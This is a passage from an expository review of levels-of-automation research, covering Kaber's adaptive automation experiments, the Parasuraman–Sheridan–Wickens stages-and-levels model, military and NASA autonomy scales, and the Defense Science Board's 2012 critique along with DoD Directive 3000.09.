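In the 1999 experiment, the computer's share of the work stayed the same except during failures. Adaptive automation changes that share during the task, for example by helping the operator only part of the time. Periods of manual control might keep the operator in practice. Kaber's 1996 doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance in dynamic control environments*, combined different levels of automation with adaptive automation. A paper that Kaber and Endsley published in 2004 appears to report the same experiment.

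In Kaber's experiment, thirty people worked on a control simulation while also watching a gauge. The gauge was a secondary task used to measure spare attention, since people with more of it tend to do better at such tasks. The experiment covered five of the ten levels: Batch Processing, Shared Control, Blended Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation. The automation was on for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest.

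The level of automation accounted for much of the variation in performance and awareness on the main task but had little influence on workload. The schedule had little effect on performance or awareness, but it was the main influence on perceived workload and on how well people watched the gauge. People reported a lower workload when the automation was on for longer.

Batch Processing again produced the best overall performance. Performance was generally best when the automation was on all the time, but Batch Processing was not the best level under that schedule. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level and the best schedule, chosen separately, will make the best combination.

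As in 1999, the levels that helped performance most were not the ones that helped awareness most. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control Information Processing Functions* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) summarises the 2004 result: people had better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring and implementing. But in the adaptive experiment the computer took over several roles at once, so nobody could tell how much of the effect came from automating the decisions, as Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues point out in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (2002).

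### Automating one role at a time

Kaber and colleagues designed their 2002 experiment to remove this flaw. Forty students in five groups of eight played a simplified air traffic control game in which they had to find aircraft and clear them to land. Most of the radar screen was dark, and the students searched it through a small movable window. The computer moved the window for one group and showed another a table of all the aircraft and their possible collisions. It showed a third group the aircraft sorted by priority, and it completed the second step of each clearance for a fourth. The fifth group had no help.

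The experimenters again judged each student's workload from a gauge. The help switched on when the student's score on the gauge fell far enough below their average in training, and switched off when it rose far enough above that average. The students adapted better to help with finding aircraft and completing clearances than to help with analysing information or making decisions. The comparison was cleaner than the earlier one but still imperfect, because the experimenters tried to even out the workload by giving the first and fourth groups five aircraft at a time and the second and third groups six.

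Perry and colleagues then used a more complex version of the game, with two airports, four runways and aircraft that the players could slow down, hold or redirect. Eight people each completed two 30-minute runs with each kind of help and two without any. Unlike in the 2004 results, people perceived the situation best when the computer helped them gather information, and help with decisions gave no comparable benefit. The researchers had expected a difference because they thought people playing the more complex game would rely on the computer's warnings and look less at the radar. Complexity is only one possible reason for the change, because the study had only eight participants and used a modified version of SAGAT.

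The type of help also affected how people performed after it switched off. During the manual periods, they landed more aircraft safely if the computer had been helping them gather or analyse information than if it had been making recommendations or handling aircraft for them. Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on recommendations needed time to readjust to spotting conflicts themselves. The poor results after the computer had handled aircraft resemble those of 1999, when people recovered badly after leaving implementation to the computer.

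### Ten minutes in a laboratory

In these experiments, some intermediate levels kept people ready to take over, especially those at which the person still carried out part of the action. At other levels, routine performance was good but recovery was poor, or the computer's help slowed people down. Two levels with neighbouring numbers could have quite different effects, so knowing which role the computer had taken over was more useful to a designer than knowing the level's number.

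Kaber and Endsley expected the benefits to carry over to foundries, refineries and nuclear power stations. But most participants were students who had just learned a laboratory task. They had no long-practised skills to lose, so the experiments could hardly test Bainbridge's concern about experts who become novices again. The 1999 trials lasted only ten minutes, whereas attention to an uneventful display tends to fail after half an hour. The automation also broke down three times in each failure trial, so participants had good reason to expect another breakdown, while an operator at a reliable plant may wait years for one. Kaber later argued for moving research away from what the critics Jamieson and Skraaning, who agreed with him on this, called "constrained artificial situations".

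## The stages-and-levels model, 2000

The early experiments suggested that a machine's effect on its operator depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. But the ten-level scale ranks only the choice of an action and its execution. An air traffic control computer might track every aircraft and predict which ones will come too close together, yet leave the controller to work out what to do. Because it offers no options for action, this computer is at level 1 in the shorter wording of the scale, the same level as having no computer at all.

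Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with such cases in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which proposed replacing the single scale with four, one for each kind of function a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The paper calls these types of automation, though later writers usually call them stages. Each stage runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be at a different level in each, so a full description of a system gives all four levels. The air traffic computer above is high on the first two stages and at the bottom of the third.

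### Three scales for air traffic control

A forerunner of the model appeared in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), produced by a panel that included Sheridan and the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The panel reprinted the ten levels but argued that they best represented the automation of decisions. It therefore kept them as the middle of three scales and added one for information and one for carrying out the action.

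The information scale had no numbered ranks. The panel listed six things that a computer can do with raw data:

- filter it, by highlighting the relevant aircraft or hiding the others;
- distribute it to the people who need it;
- transform it, for example by calculating when two aircraft will meet;
- estimate how confident the user should be in it;
- check it, by comparing one sensor with another;
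- respond to users' requests for it, at a higher level if users can ask in ordinary language than if they have to type an exact string of commands.

A system with the highest level of information automation would do all six to a high degree.

The scale for carrying out the action had only two positions. A controller could speak an instruction to a pilot over the radio, or press one key to have the computer send it. The panel applied this scale only at the lower levels of the decision scale, because at the higher levels the computer always carries out the action.

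Two years later, Parasuraman and colleagues split the information scale into separate scales for acquiring and analyzing information, and replaced the two positions for implementing actions with a range of levels.

### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues based their stages of automation on a simple model of how people process information. In that model, people first sense things and direct their attention, then hold what they have perceived in memory and reason about it, then decide, and then respond. Each stage of automation supports or replaces the matching human stage.

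| Stage | What a person would otherwise do | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Look, listen and direct attention | The machine moves a sensor in a fixed pattern | The machine filters the data and shows only selected items |
| Information analysis | Combine information in memory and draw inferences | The machine projects one quantity forward, such as an aircraft's course | The machine combines many quantities into one value or a summary that suits the situation |
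| Decision and action selection | Choose among options | The machine lists the options | The machine chooses without consulting the person |
| Action implementation | Act by hand or voice | The person does most of the steps | The machine does all of them |

Two aircraft that are 64 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots will meet in four minutes. Radar acquires their positions and speeds, and a computer analyses them to calculate the time. If the computer also recommends that one aircraft descend, it has moved on to the decision stage. Parasuraman and colleagues separate analysis from decision because a decision depends on the costs and values of different outcomes. The computer can calculate the time from the radar data alone, but its choice of which aircraft should descend also depends on how much weight the programmer gave to delay, fuel and the risk of a new conflict at a lower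 altitude.

The level of automation within a stage also matters. If a computer highlights some aircraft and dims the rest, the controller can still notice one that it wrongly dimmed. Mistakes are much harder to catch if the computer removes the rest from the screen instead.

The ten levels of 1978 make little sense outside the decision stage. Level 6 applied to sensing, for example, would require a radar to announce each sweep of its antenna and give the controller time to veto it. The levels don't fit the decision stage exactly either, because from level 5 upwards the computer executes the action as well as selecting it, so those levels cover the third and fourth stages together.

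### The design procedure

A designer who follows Parasuraman and colleagues first decides which stages to automate. The National Research Council panel advised basing this choice on what people do well and badly, rather than automating something merely because the technology exists. Air traffic controllers are poor at noticing rare and unexpected events, projecting complicated flight paths and holding a lot in memory while they solve a problem. They are good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view, especially problems that call for creativity or knowledge from another field. These strengths and weaknesses suggest automating information acquisition and analysis before decisions.

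The designer then picks a provisional level for each stage and tests it against the primary criteria, which concern its effects on the people who will use the system:

- **Workload.** Automation should reduce the effort of the job, but a system that is awkward to set up can add to it, often at the busiest moments.
- **Situation awareness.** People tend to notice changes less when someone or something else is making them.
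- **Complacency.** Operators may stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and then miss the rare occasion when it is wrong.
- **Skill loss.** Operators may get too little practice to take over well, as Bainbridge warned.

The results of these tests limit the levels of automation a designer should consider. In an example from Parasuraman and colleagues, performance is better at level 4 than under manual control but deteriorates above level 6. The designer would then choose among levels 4 to 6 using secondary criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions.

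Engineers can estimate reliability with a fault tree, which traces a major failure back to the smaller ones that could cause it. In the National Research Council's example, the radar function fails if the antennas, computers, displays or controller's attention fail. If a system needs all four of its parts to work, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 3.9 per cent chance of failing. A main computer and its backup, each with the same independent 1 per cent chance, have only a 0.01 per cent chance of both failing.

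The panel warned against trusting the totals from such calculations, because estimates close to 0 or 1 have wide margins of error and analysts cannot list every cause. For example, a construction worker cut the power to New York's radar control centre with a digger, which analysts are unlikely to have predicted. The panel had more confidence in using fault trees to find the tasks where human error matters most. In a 1981 study of nuclear safety, analysts repeated the calculation with a range of assumed human error rates, which showed where people's mistakes greatly affected the outcome even though nobody knew the true rates.

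The other main secondary criterion is risk, the probability of a wrong action multiplied by the harm it causes. Suppose that a computer wrongly transfers an aircraft to another controller once in 1,000 times, causing 1 unit of harm, and sends a dangerous instruction to a pilot once in 100,000 times, causing 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.001 units per transfer and 0.1 units per instruction, so the instruction is a hundred times riskier even though the computer gets it wrong far less often.

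If the secondary criteria rule out a level, the designer picks another and repeats the tests on people. The panel wanted this checking to continue after installation, with a gradual introduction, close monitoring and a way to respond quickly to problems.

Parasuraman and colleagues present their model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. The procedure specifies what to measure but has no formula for weighing one result against another. A designer considering Batch Processing, which did well in the 1999 experiment until the automation failed, would still have to judge how much the poor recovery from that failure mattered.

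### The recommended profile for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future air traffic control systems and made a different recommendation for each stage, in line with the panel's 1998 advice.

| Stage | Recommended level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High, if the system proves reliable | The computer tracks aircraft and highlights those that need attention |
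| Information analysis | High, if the system proves reliable | The computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close |
| Decision and action selection | High for low-risk decisions; otherwise no higher than level 4 | The computer may decide by itself when to transfer an aircraft to the next controller, but may only suggest that an aircraft descend |
| Action implementation | May be high if the controller has made the decision | One key sends the instruction to the aircraft |

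At level 4 the computer suggests a single option and leaves the decision to the controller. Level 4 is the ceiling for risky decisions because their results are hard to predict. Little can go wrong when a computer transfers an aircraft to another controller, but a pilot told to climb may be unable to comply or may misunderstand, and the controller then has to understand the traffic well enough to step in. Parasuraman and colleagues made an exception for emergencies in which no person could act in time, such as those that trigger a reactor's automatic shutdown.

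Separating the stages makes this ceiling less clear than it looks. At level 4, a controller may see "descend to 31,000 feet" on the screen and press one key to send it. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the controller approves, which may also take one keypress. The controller does almost the same thing in both cases, so a system could stay within the ceiling and still work like one that exceeds it.

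Parasuraman and colleagues relied on the act of choosing to give the controller another chance to review the computer's suggestion. But the controller may only check the suggestion passively, which is the problem that worried Endsley and Kiris in 1995. The ceiling therefore keeps risky decisions under the controller's authority without ensuring that the controller understands them.

### Objections and the reply of 2008

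Two years after the model appeared, Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticized the general practice of dividing functions between people and machines. They argued that such methods assume a machine can substitute for a person in one function without changing the rest of the job. In their view, automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A controller who receives a conflict predictor, for instance, has to learn when to believe it and may start to scan the radar differently. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

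Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They objected that their critics had caricatured the model as "abracadabra" and had made factual and conceptual errors in describing it. They also answered a broader charge, which Sidney Dekker had repeated with Erik Hollnagel in 2004, that situation awareness, workload and trust are folk models, everyday notions with no scientific standing. They cited a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance.

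This second argument was important to the model because workload and situation awareness are among its primary criteria. If researchers could not measure them, designers could not test a provisional level. The reply is strong on this point because techniques such as SAGAT can produce results that contradict a theory, as they did in the 1999 experiment.

The reply is also right that the model does not treat automation as a simple swap. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination. Dekker and Woods made a similar point against such methods two years later. But the profile does not record coordination. Two computers that suggest the same descent have identical profiles even if only one shows its reasons. A designer would discover the difference only in the tests on people, and the model would not explain it.

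Another objection is that work does not pass through four stages in order. A controller who is about to decide may look for more information, and an action often reveals something that changes the analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted in 2000 that the stages overlap and that people often work in cycles, but defended the sequence as a useful simplification in practice. The National Research Council panel had likewise called it convenient to treat acquisition and action selection separately, although the two interact.

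The simplification can make machines hard to classify. A computer can turn the time until two aircraft meet into a priority score, which the panel counted as information processing. But sorting aircraft by priority is already a decision about which one the controller should deal with first, so two analysts could reasonably give the same machine different profiles.

The levels are also hard to compare across stages. They rank how much the computer processes the data at the acquisition stage, how much authority it has at the decision stage, and how many steps it carries out at the implementation stage. A "high" level of filtering and a "high" level of deciding have no common unit, so nobody can say whether they represent equal amounts of automation.

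With only three levels per stage (manual, low and high), the model's four stages allow 81 profiles. Researchers cannot run an experiment on every profile, so they need a way to apply results from one to another. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, warn that using a separate hierarchy for each stage may lead researchers to describe unique cases instead of making general predictions that help designers.

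### Back to a single rank

Wickens and other researchers later combined stages and levels into one rank, the degree of automation. They wanted to test the lumberjack effect, the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Testing this across many experiments requires a common way to rank systems from less to more automated, which a profile of four levels does not provide.

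The rank rests on three rules, which apply when everything else is equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation than an earlier one at the same level.
3. A system that is higher on both counts, or that automates additional stages, is therefore more automated.

Suppose 0 stands for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high. A system with the profile 2-1-0-0 acquires information at a high level, analyses it at a low level and leaves the rest to the person. A 2-2-0-0 system has a higher degree of automation because it also analyses information at a high level. The degree is higher still for a 2-2-1-0 system, which also gives some help with decisions.

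The rules cannot rank 2-2-0-0 against 1-1-1-0, because the first system does more with the information while the second reaches a later stage. Ranking them would require knowing how many steps of analysis equal one step of deciding, which no researcher has established. This problem is common. The 81 profiles form 3,240 pairs, and one system is at least as high as the other at every stage in only 1,215 of them. The second rule settles some of the remaining 2,025 pairs but not all. The degree of automation is therefore a partial ranking, which works for experiments whose conditions can be ranked by these rules.

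Anyone who uses the rank also assumes that the levels form an ordered scale. The National Research Council panel, which Wickens chaired, had described its own scales as qualitative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations". Treating the levels as ordered is reasonable within the decision stage, at least up to level 7. The second rule is harder to justify. Suppose one air traffic system sends the controller's instructions at the press of a key and another predicts every conflict. The rule counts the first as more automated because sending an instruction belongs to the last stage, even though the controller who uses it does all of the thinking.

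Researchers have rarely had to rank such a pair, because systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too. But this makes experimental results harder to interpret. When an experimenter adds recommendations to a system that already analyses information, the system automates both more stages and a later stage. If people then recover poorly from a failure, the cause could be that the machine took over the decision in particular, or that it took over more of the work overall. Researchers cannot separate these causes using a single rank, although the four-stage model made the distinction possible.

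A single order of automation levels does not work for aircraft cockpits. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report by a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that researchers can draw valid conclusions about the effects of the degree of automation by ranking experimental conditions.

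Wickens defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that the trade-off model built on degree of automation could meet designers' needs if it were simplified in some ways and elaborated in others.

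## Military and space autonomy scales, 2000 to 2012

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote for designers who had to divide a task between a person and a machine. US defence planners took up levels at about the same time, when they had to decide which unmanned aircraft to develop over the next 25 years. They wanted to know how advanced each aircraft was, so they used levels to measure technical progress.

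Some defence researchers kept to the older use of levels, which described the arrangement between operator and machine, whereas the planners' levels described the machine itself. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan reprint the 1978 scale and discuss the Patriot missile system, whose two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6. In semi-automatic mode, which they call management by consent, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, or management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch. They judge this too short to recognise a false target on the radar or to check whether an aircraft is friendly. The operator can change the level by switching modes, though Patriot is equally advanced in both.

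### Autonomous Control Levels

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed a scale for unmanned aircraft called the Autonomous Control Levels. Bruce Clough, an engineer at the laboratory, described it in 2002. To find a way to measure autonomy, the laboratory's team turned to research on people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* quotes their reasoning: "Machines replace humans—so why not look at the human effectiveness community for metrics?"

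The laboratory chose the OODA loop, Air Force officer John Boyd's description of decision-making. A pilot observes the situation, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts. The laboratory gave each step a column and ranked what an aircraft could do at that step. Pentagon planners used a version with shorter labels and no level 0.

| Level | Laboratory's name | What the aircraft can do | Label in Pentagon roadmaps |
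|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Obey a pilot on the ground | |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Follow a plan loaded before take-off | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Check its own condition and switch to a new plan sent from the ground | Real-time health diagnosis |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | Compensate for most control failures, and go home if it can no longer do the mission | Adapt to failures and flight conditions |
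| 4 | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | Replan its own route when something changes | Onboard route replan |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Carry out an assigned plan as part of a group | Group coordination |
| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Plan routes with the group to reach an assigned goal | Group tactical replan |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Predict nearby events and plan its own tasks towards the group's goal | Group tactical goals |
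| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infer what others intend, and pursue a broad goal with the group under minimal supervision | Distributed control |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Pursue a broad goal with the group without supervision | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Do its job with little guidance | Fully autonomous swarms |

At level 4, an aircraft receives data from friendly aircraft (the "observe" column), diagnoses its own faults and allows for them ("orient"), replans its route ("decide"), and completes the plan that people assigned ("act"). An aircraft might be at level 4 in one column and level 2 in another, so assigning a single level to the whole aircraft requires some rule for combining the columns.

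From level 5 upwards, the scale mostly ranks aircraft by how well they work in groups. An aircraft that works alone is therefore hard to place above level 4, however little help it needs. The scale describes the operator's role mainly as supervision that decreases at higher levels. An aircraft's level doesn't show whether an operator has to approve an attack or can veto one, because an aircraft at level 6 might have either arrangement.

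The four columns resemble the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, but the laboratory's team named the OODA loop as the source.

Pentagon planners used the levels to forecast technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) contains a series of trends modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. A chart of autonomous control levels appears beside one of processor speeds. The comparison is misleading. A doubling of transistors is the same proportional change in any decade, but nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 equals the step from 5 to 6, so the slope of a line through the levels has no clear meaning.

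The roadmaps' charts put Pioneer and Predator, which were already in service, near the bottom of the scale and Global Hawk, a long-range reconnaissance aircraft, slightly higher. Planned combat aircraft were around the middle. The next edition, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002), presented the ten levels as a standard for measuring progress. Its planners expected weapon delivery to depend on greater autonomy because it involves many decisions in a short time. But none of the roadmap's ten priority goals required an aircraft to reach a particular level.

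The 2002 roadmap describes a separate five-level control system for operators on the ground. At level 1, the operator only receives images second-hand, and at level 5, the operator controls the aircraft from take-off to landing. Because these levels rise as the human gains control, "level 5" has nearly opposite meanings in two parts of the document.

### ALFUS: three axes instead of one

By 2003 the Air Force laboratory had the Autonomous Control Levels, and the Army Science Board, an advisory panel, had its own set of levels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a working group to develop common definitions and measures, which became the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. The group's early documents cite both sets, and NIST lists Clough among the contributors. These records show that ALFUS borrowed from the Autonomous Control Levels,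 but it also covered ground vehicles and ships.

The group defined autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act towards goals that people assign. This is closer to capability than to autonomy's usual meaning of operating without human involvement, which became only one part of the measure. In *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2003) used separate tiers for a subsystem, a whole system and a group of systems. Within each tier they considered the difficulty of the task and the environment, the amount of human involvement and several measures of quality.

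The later framework concentrates on three axes:

- **Mission complexity** covers how many different tasks the machine has to perform and how much planning and coordination they need.
- **Environmental complexity** covers such things as terrain, weather and obstacles.
- **Human independence** rises as people have to do less planning, steering and correcting.

A machine near level 0 does simple tasks in a simple environment under remote control. A machine at level 10 would perform the most complex missions in extreme environments with almost no human involvement. According to NIST's summary, it would have to be able to build the most detailed map its mission needs and work without a communication link to its operator.

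Suppose a ground robot carries medicine between two camps. It plans a route, drives along a track and crosses a shallow river, where an operator steers it remotely. An evaluator might score each task from 0 to 10 on each axis. The scores here are illustrative.

| Task | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Drive along the track | 3 | 4 | 9 |
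| Cross the river | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

In outline, the ALFUS method breaks a mission into tasks, scores each task on a set of measures, and combines the scores using weights. If a robot scores 4, 5 and 6 on the three axes and the axes count equally, its overall level is (4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 3 = 5. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2006) describes a spreadsheet for the detailed calculation and a simpler summary model.

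The result depends on the weights the evaluator chooses. If driving takes 80 per cent of the trip and the other tasks 10 per cent each, weighting the tasks by time gives a score of 8.1 for human independence. Giving the river half the weight, because the robot is most likely to get stuck there, and dividing the rest equally gives 4.75. The overall level falls only from 5.2 to 4.8, because the scores on the other axes change too. A commander who sees only "level 5" would not learn that the robot needs an operator at the river.

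Adding the axis scores can also give very different machines the same result. A warehouse cart might score 2 for its simple work, 3 for its clear floor and 10 for needing no help. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through a collapsed building might score 6, 8 and 1 on the same axes. Both average 5. The axes are not independent either, because the same robot may need more help when it leaves the track for rough ground. Its level therefore applies only to a particular mission in a particular place. The working group acknowledged this by calling what it measured "contextual autonomous capability".

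A single number was still attractive because the measures had many users. *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, by Huang, Messina and colleagues, says that measures of autonomy must cover many dimensions and serve many audiences. A general comparing robots may want one figure, while a test engineer needs the separate scores. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) suggests uses in the military, homeland security and manufacturing, and still discusses unresolved issues. The three separate scores are more useful than a single number because a buyer can compare them with the intended mission.

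The group later became a subcommittee of the Society of Automotive Engineers, according to Huang in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*. The society, now SAE International, also published the driving levels, but that is not evidence that one scale derives from the other.

### NASA's level for each function

In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski objected to the assumption that more autonomy is always better. The three NASA engineers were developing a prototype flight manager, a program that would monitor a spacecraft and replan its flight if necessary. They found many published tests of how intelligent a finished machine was, but no method for deciding during design how autonomous it should be.

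During the Apollo programme, NASA left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground because computers were slow and had little memory. It did the same for the Space Shuttle, largely to save money. Better computers let the designers of the next spacecraft choose whether to move decisions on board. Some decisions in flight had to be made within a fraction of a second, and NASA also wanted an uncrewed rescue vehicle that could launch and reach a crew.

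Proud and colleagues divided the flight manager into functions and classed each as observing, orienting, deciding or acting. They then wrote eight levels for each class:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human gathers and monitors all data | Human analyses, predicts and interprets | Human ranks the options unaided | Only the human can act |
| 2 | Human leads, with the computer as backup | Human leads the analysis, with the computer as backup | Human ranks them, using the computer as a tool | Human acts, with the computer as backup |
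| 3 | Computer shows all data unfiltered, and human is the main monitor | Computer leads the analysis with human backup, and human interprets | Both rank them, and the human's ranking has priority | Computer acts once the human approves |
| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses and predicts, and human interprets | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking has priority | Computer acts unless the human vetoes within a fixed time |
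| 5 | Computer shows filtered data without priorities | Computer also interprets, with human backup | Computer ranks them and shows all results with reasons | As level 4, but the time depends on the situation |
| 6 | Computer filters and prioritises the data it shows | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shortlist with reasons | Computer acts and reports, and human can override afterwards |
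| 7 | Computer shows only that it is working | Computer shows results only in programmed circumstances | Computer shows a shortlist without reasons | As level 6, but the computer reports only if the situation requires it |
| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts and allows no human involvement |

To choose a level for a function, designers, programmers and operators answer a questionnaire, which has 35 questions for a "decide" function. The answers produce two limits. The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the computer with the function, and the cost/benefit limit is the level that gives the best return for the money. Designers use the lower of the two. For example, if the trust limit for choosing a landing site is 4 and the cost/benefit limit is 6, they build the function at level 4 or try to raise the trust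 limit through testing and training.

One question about trust is how much people would have to guess what the computer "really meant". In an example from Proud and colleagues, data during an ascent show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds. The computer recommends an emergency landing at Morón in Spain because it ignores the thrust from those 20 seconds. A person who took that thrust into account would choose Zaragoza. The more such corrections a function needs, the less suitable it is for a high level of autonomy.

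In sample results from NASA's Orbital Space Plane project, ascent functions scored higher than functions in other phases of flight, and "decide" functions scored lowest in each phase. Proud and colleagues considered this reasonable, since there is little time during ascent and NASA was used to leaving decisions to people. But they had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a score of 5 on the questionnaire did not necessarily mean level 5 in the table. The results could only show which functions should be more autonomous than others, and they partly reflected the habits of the people who answered.

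This scale draws more clearly on the earlier research than the other military and space scales here. Proud and colleagues reprint the ten levels in the shorter wording from Sheridan's 1992 book, and say that their own top and bottom levels are similar. They noticed that Sheridan's levels 2 to 4 concern who decides and levels 5 to 9 concern how the computer carries out the decision, so they looked for others who had separated the two and found the four stages published in 2000. They took their column names from Boyd and also cite Clough's work.

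The "act" column keeps much of the upper half of the ten-level scale, including approval at level 3 and a veto at levels 4 and 5. At levels 6 and 7 it adds the chance to override an action after the computer has started it, which the ten-level scale lacks. Kennedy's *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions* (2005) reproduced NASA's table and the 2000 model while developing a five-stage version for crewed Army vehicles.

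### The Defense Science Board's advice to abandon levels

A decade after the first roadmaps, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommends that the Defense Department abandon such levels. The report defines autonomy as a capability that allows some action of a system to be automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing.

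The task force traced the problem to a misuse of Sheridan's levels. In its view, Sheridan had provided a vocabulary for how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission. Most of the roadmaps appeared to rely on popularised versions of this work and had turned the descriptions into milestones of increasing difficulty. The task force cited Sheridan's 1992 book and described the early work as research for NASA, although Sheridan and Verplank wrote their 1978 report for the Office of Naval Research.

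Its main technical objection is that a vehicle, like the nut program of 1978, operates at more than one level. A drone can hold its course automatically while an operator examines its video and a commander decides what to do next, and this division of work may change when the drone finds a target.

The task force also argued that levels directed money towards what the computer could do instead of what people and computers could achieve together. Engineers built specific functions and neglected the displays that would show operators whether the machine was still doing what they wanted. The resulting systems were brittle, meaning that they worked in expected conditions but failed when something changed, so the services had to add staff to compensate. Talk of progress towards full autonomy also made commanders fear uncontrolled machines. The task force replied that there are no fully autonomous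 systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

In place of levels, it proposed that designers examine a system from three points of view:

1. **Who uses it.** The operator of a vehicle, the leader of a team and the commander of a mission make different decisions, and a computer might help with any of them.
2. **When they use it.** A computer can help to plan a flight, respond to changes on the way, and land the aircraft afterwards, with a different division of work in each phase.
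3. **What they give up.** A gain in one part of the system can cause a loss elsewhere.

The third view includes five trade-offs:

| Area | Trade-off | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions or resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes more brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency or thoroughness | People and machines persist with a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Centralised or distributed action | Coordination becomes costly |
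| Perspectives | Local or global views | Too much data slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The task force's example of the first trade-off is the demand for drone patrols. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. The example shows how a new capability can increase the need for staff, but not that using levels caused the increase, since the services might have asked for more patrols under any planning method. The task force doesn't compare projects that used levels with projects that did not.

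Its objections apply most strongly to the Autonomous Control Levels, which rate an aircraft with one number and largely leave out its operators. They apply less to NASA's method, in which each function has its own level and a low level is a legitimate choice. The new framework requires designers to make much the same decisions about who does what, but it has no ranks for recording them. A programme manager could use it to find a neglected problem, but not to specify in a contract how automatic a function should be.

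The task force's advice had some effect on research planning. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's research programme, begins with the task force's definition of autonomy and three-part framework.

### How the Pentagon classifies autonomy now

The Pentagon's formal categories apply to weapons and have no numbers. They come from Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012, four months after the task force's report, and revised in January 2023. The categories depend on who selects the target and whether an operator can intervene:

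- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

A missile that steers itself for an hour towards a ship chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. A much simpler gun that selects and shoots at incoming rockets by itself is autonomous, and it is also operator-supervised if somebody can stop it in time. The categories therefore rank weapons by who has authority over the decision to attack a target, and a weapon can change category without becoming more advanced. The distinction between semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons resembles the one between approval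 and veto on the 1978 scale, but the directive draws on law and military policy, and the resemblance is not evidence that the distinction was borrowed from the scale.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not rank these levels on a scale. It also does not prohibit autonomous weapons. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the Defense Science Board stressed in a later study that developing lethal autonomous weapons requires a much more rigorous review and approval process.

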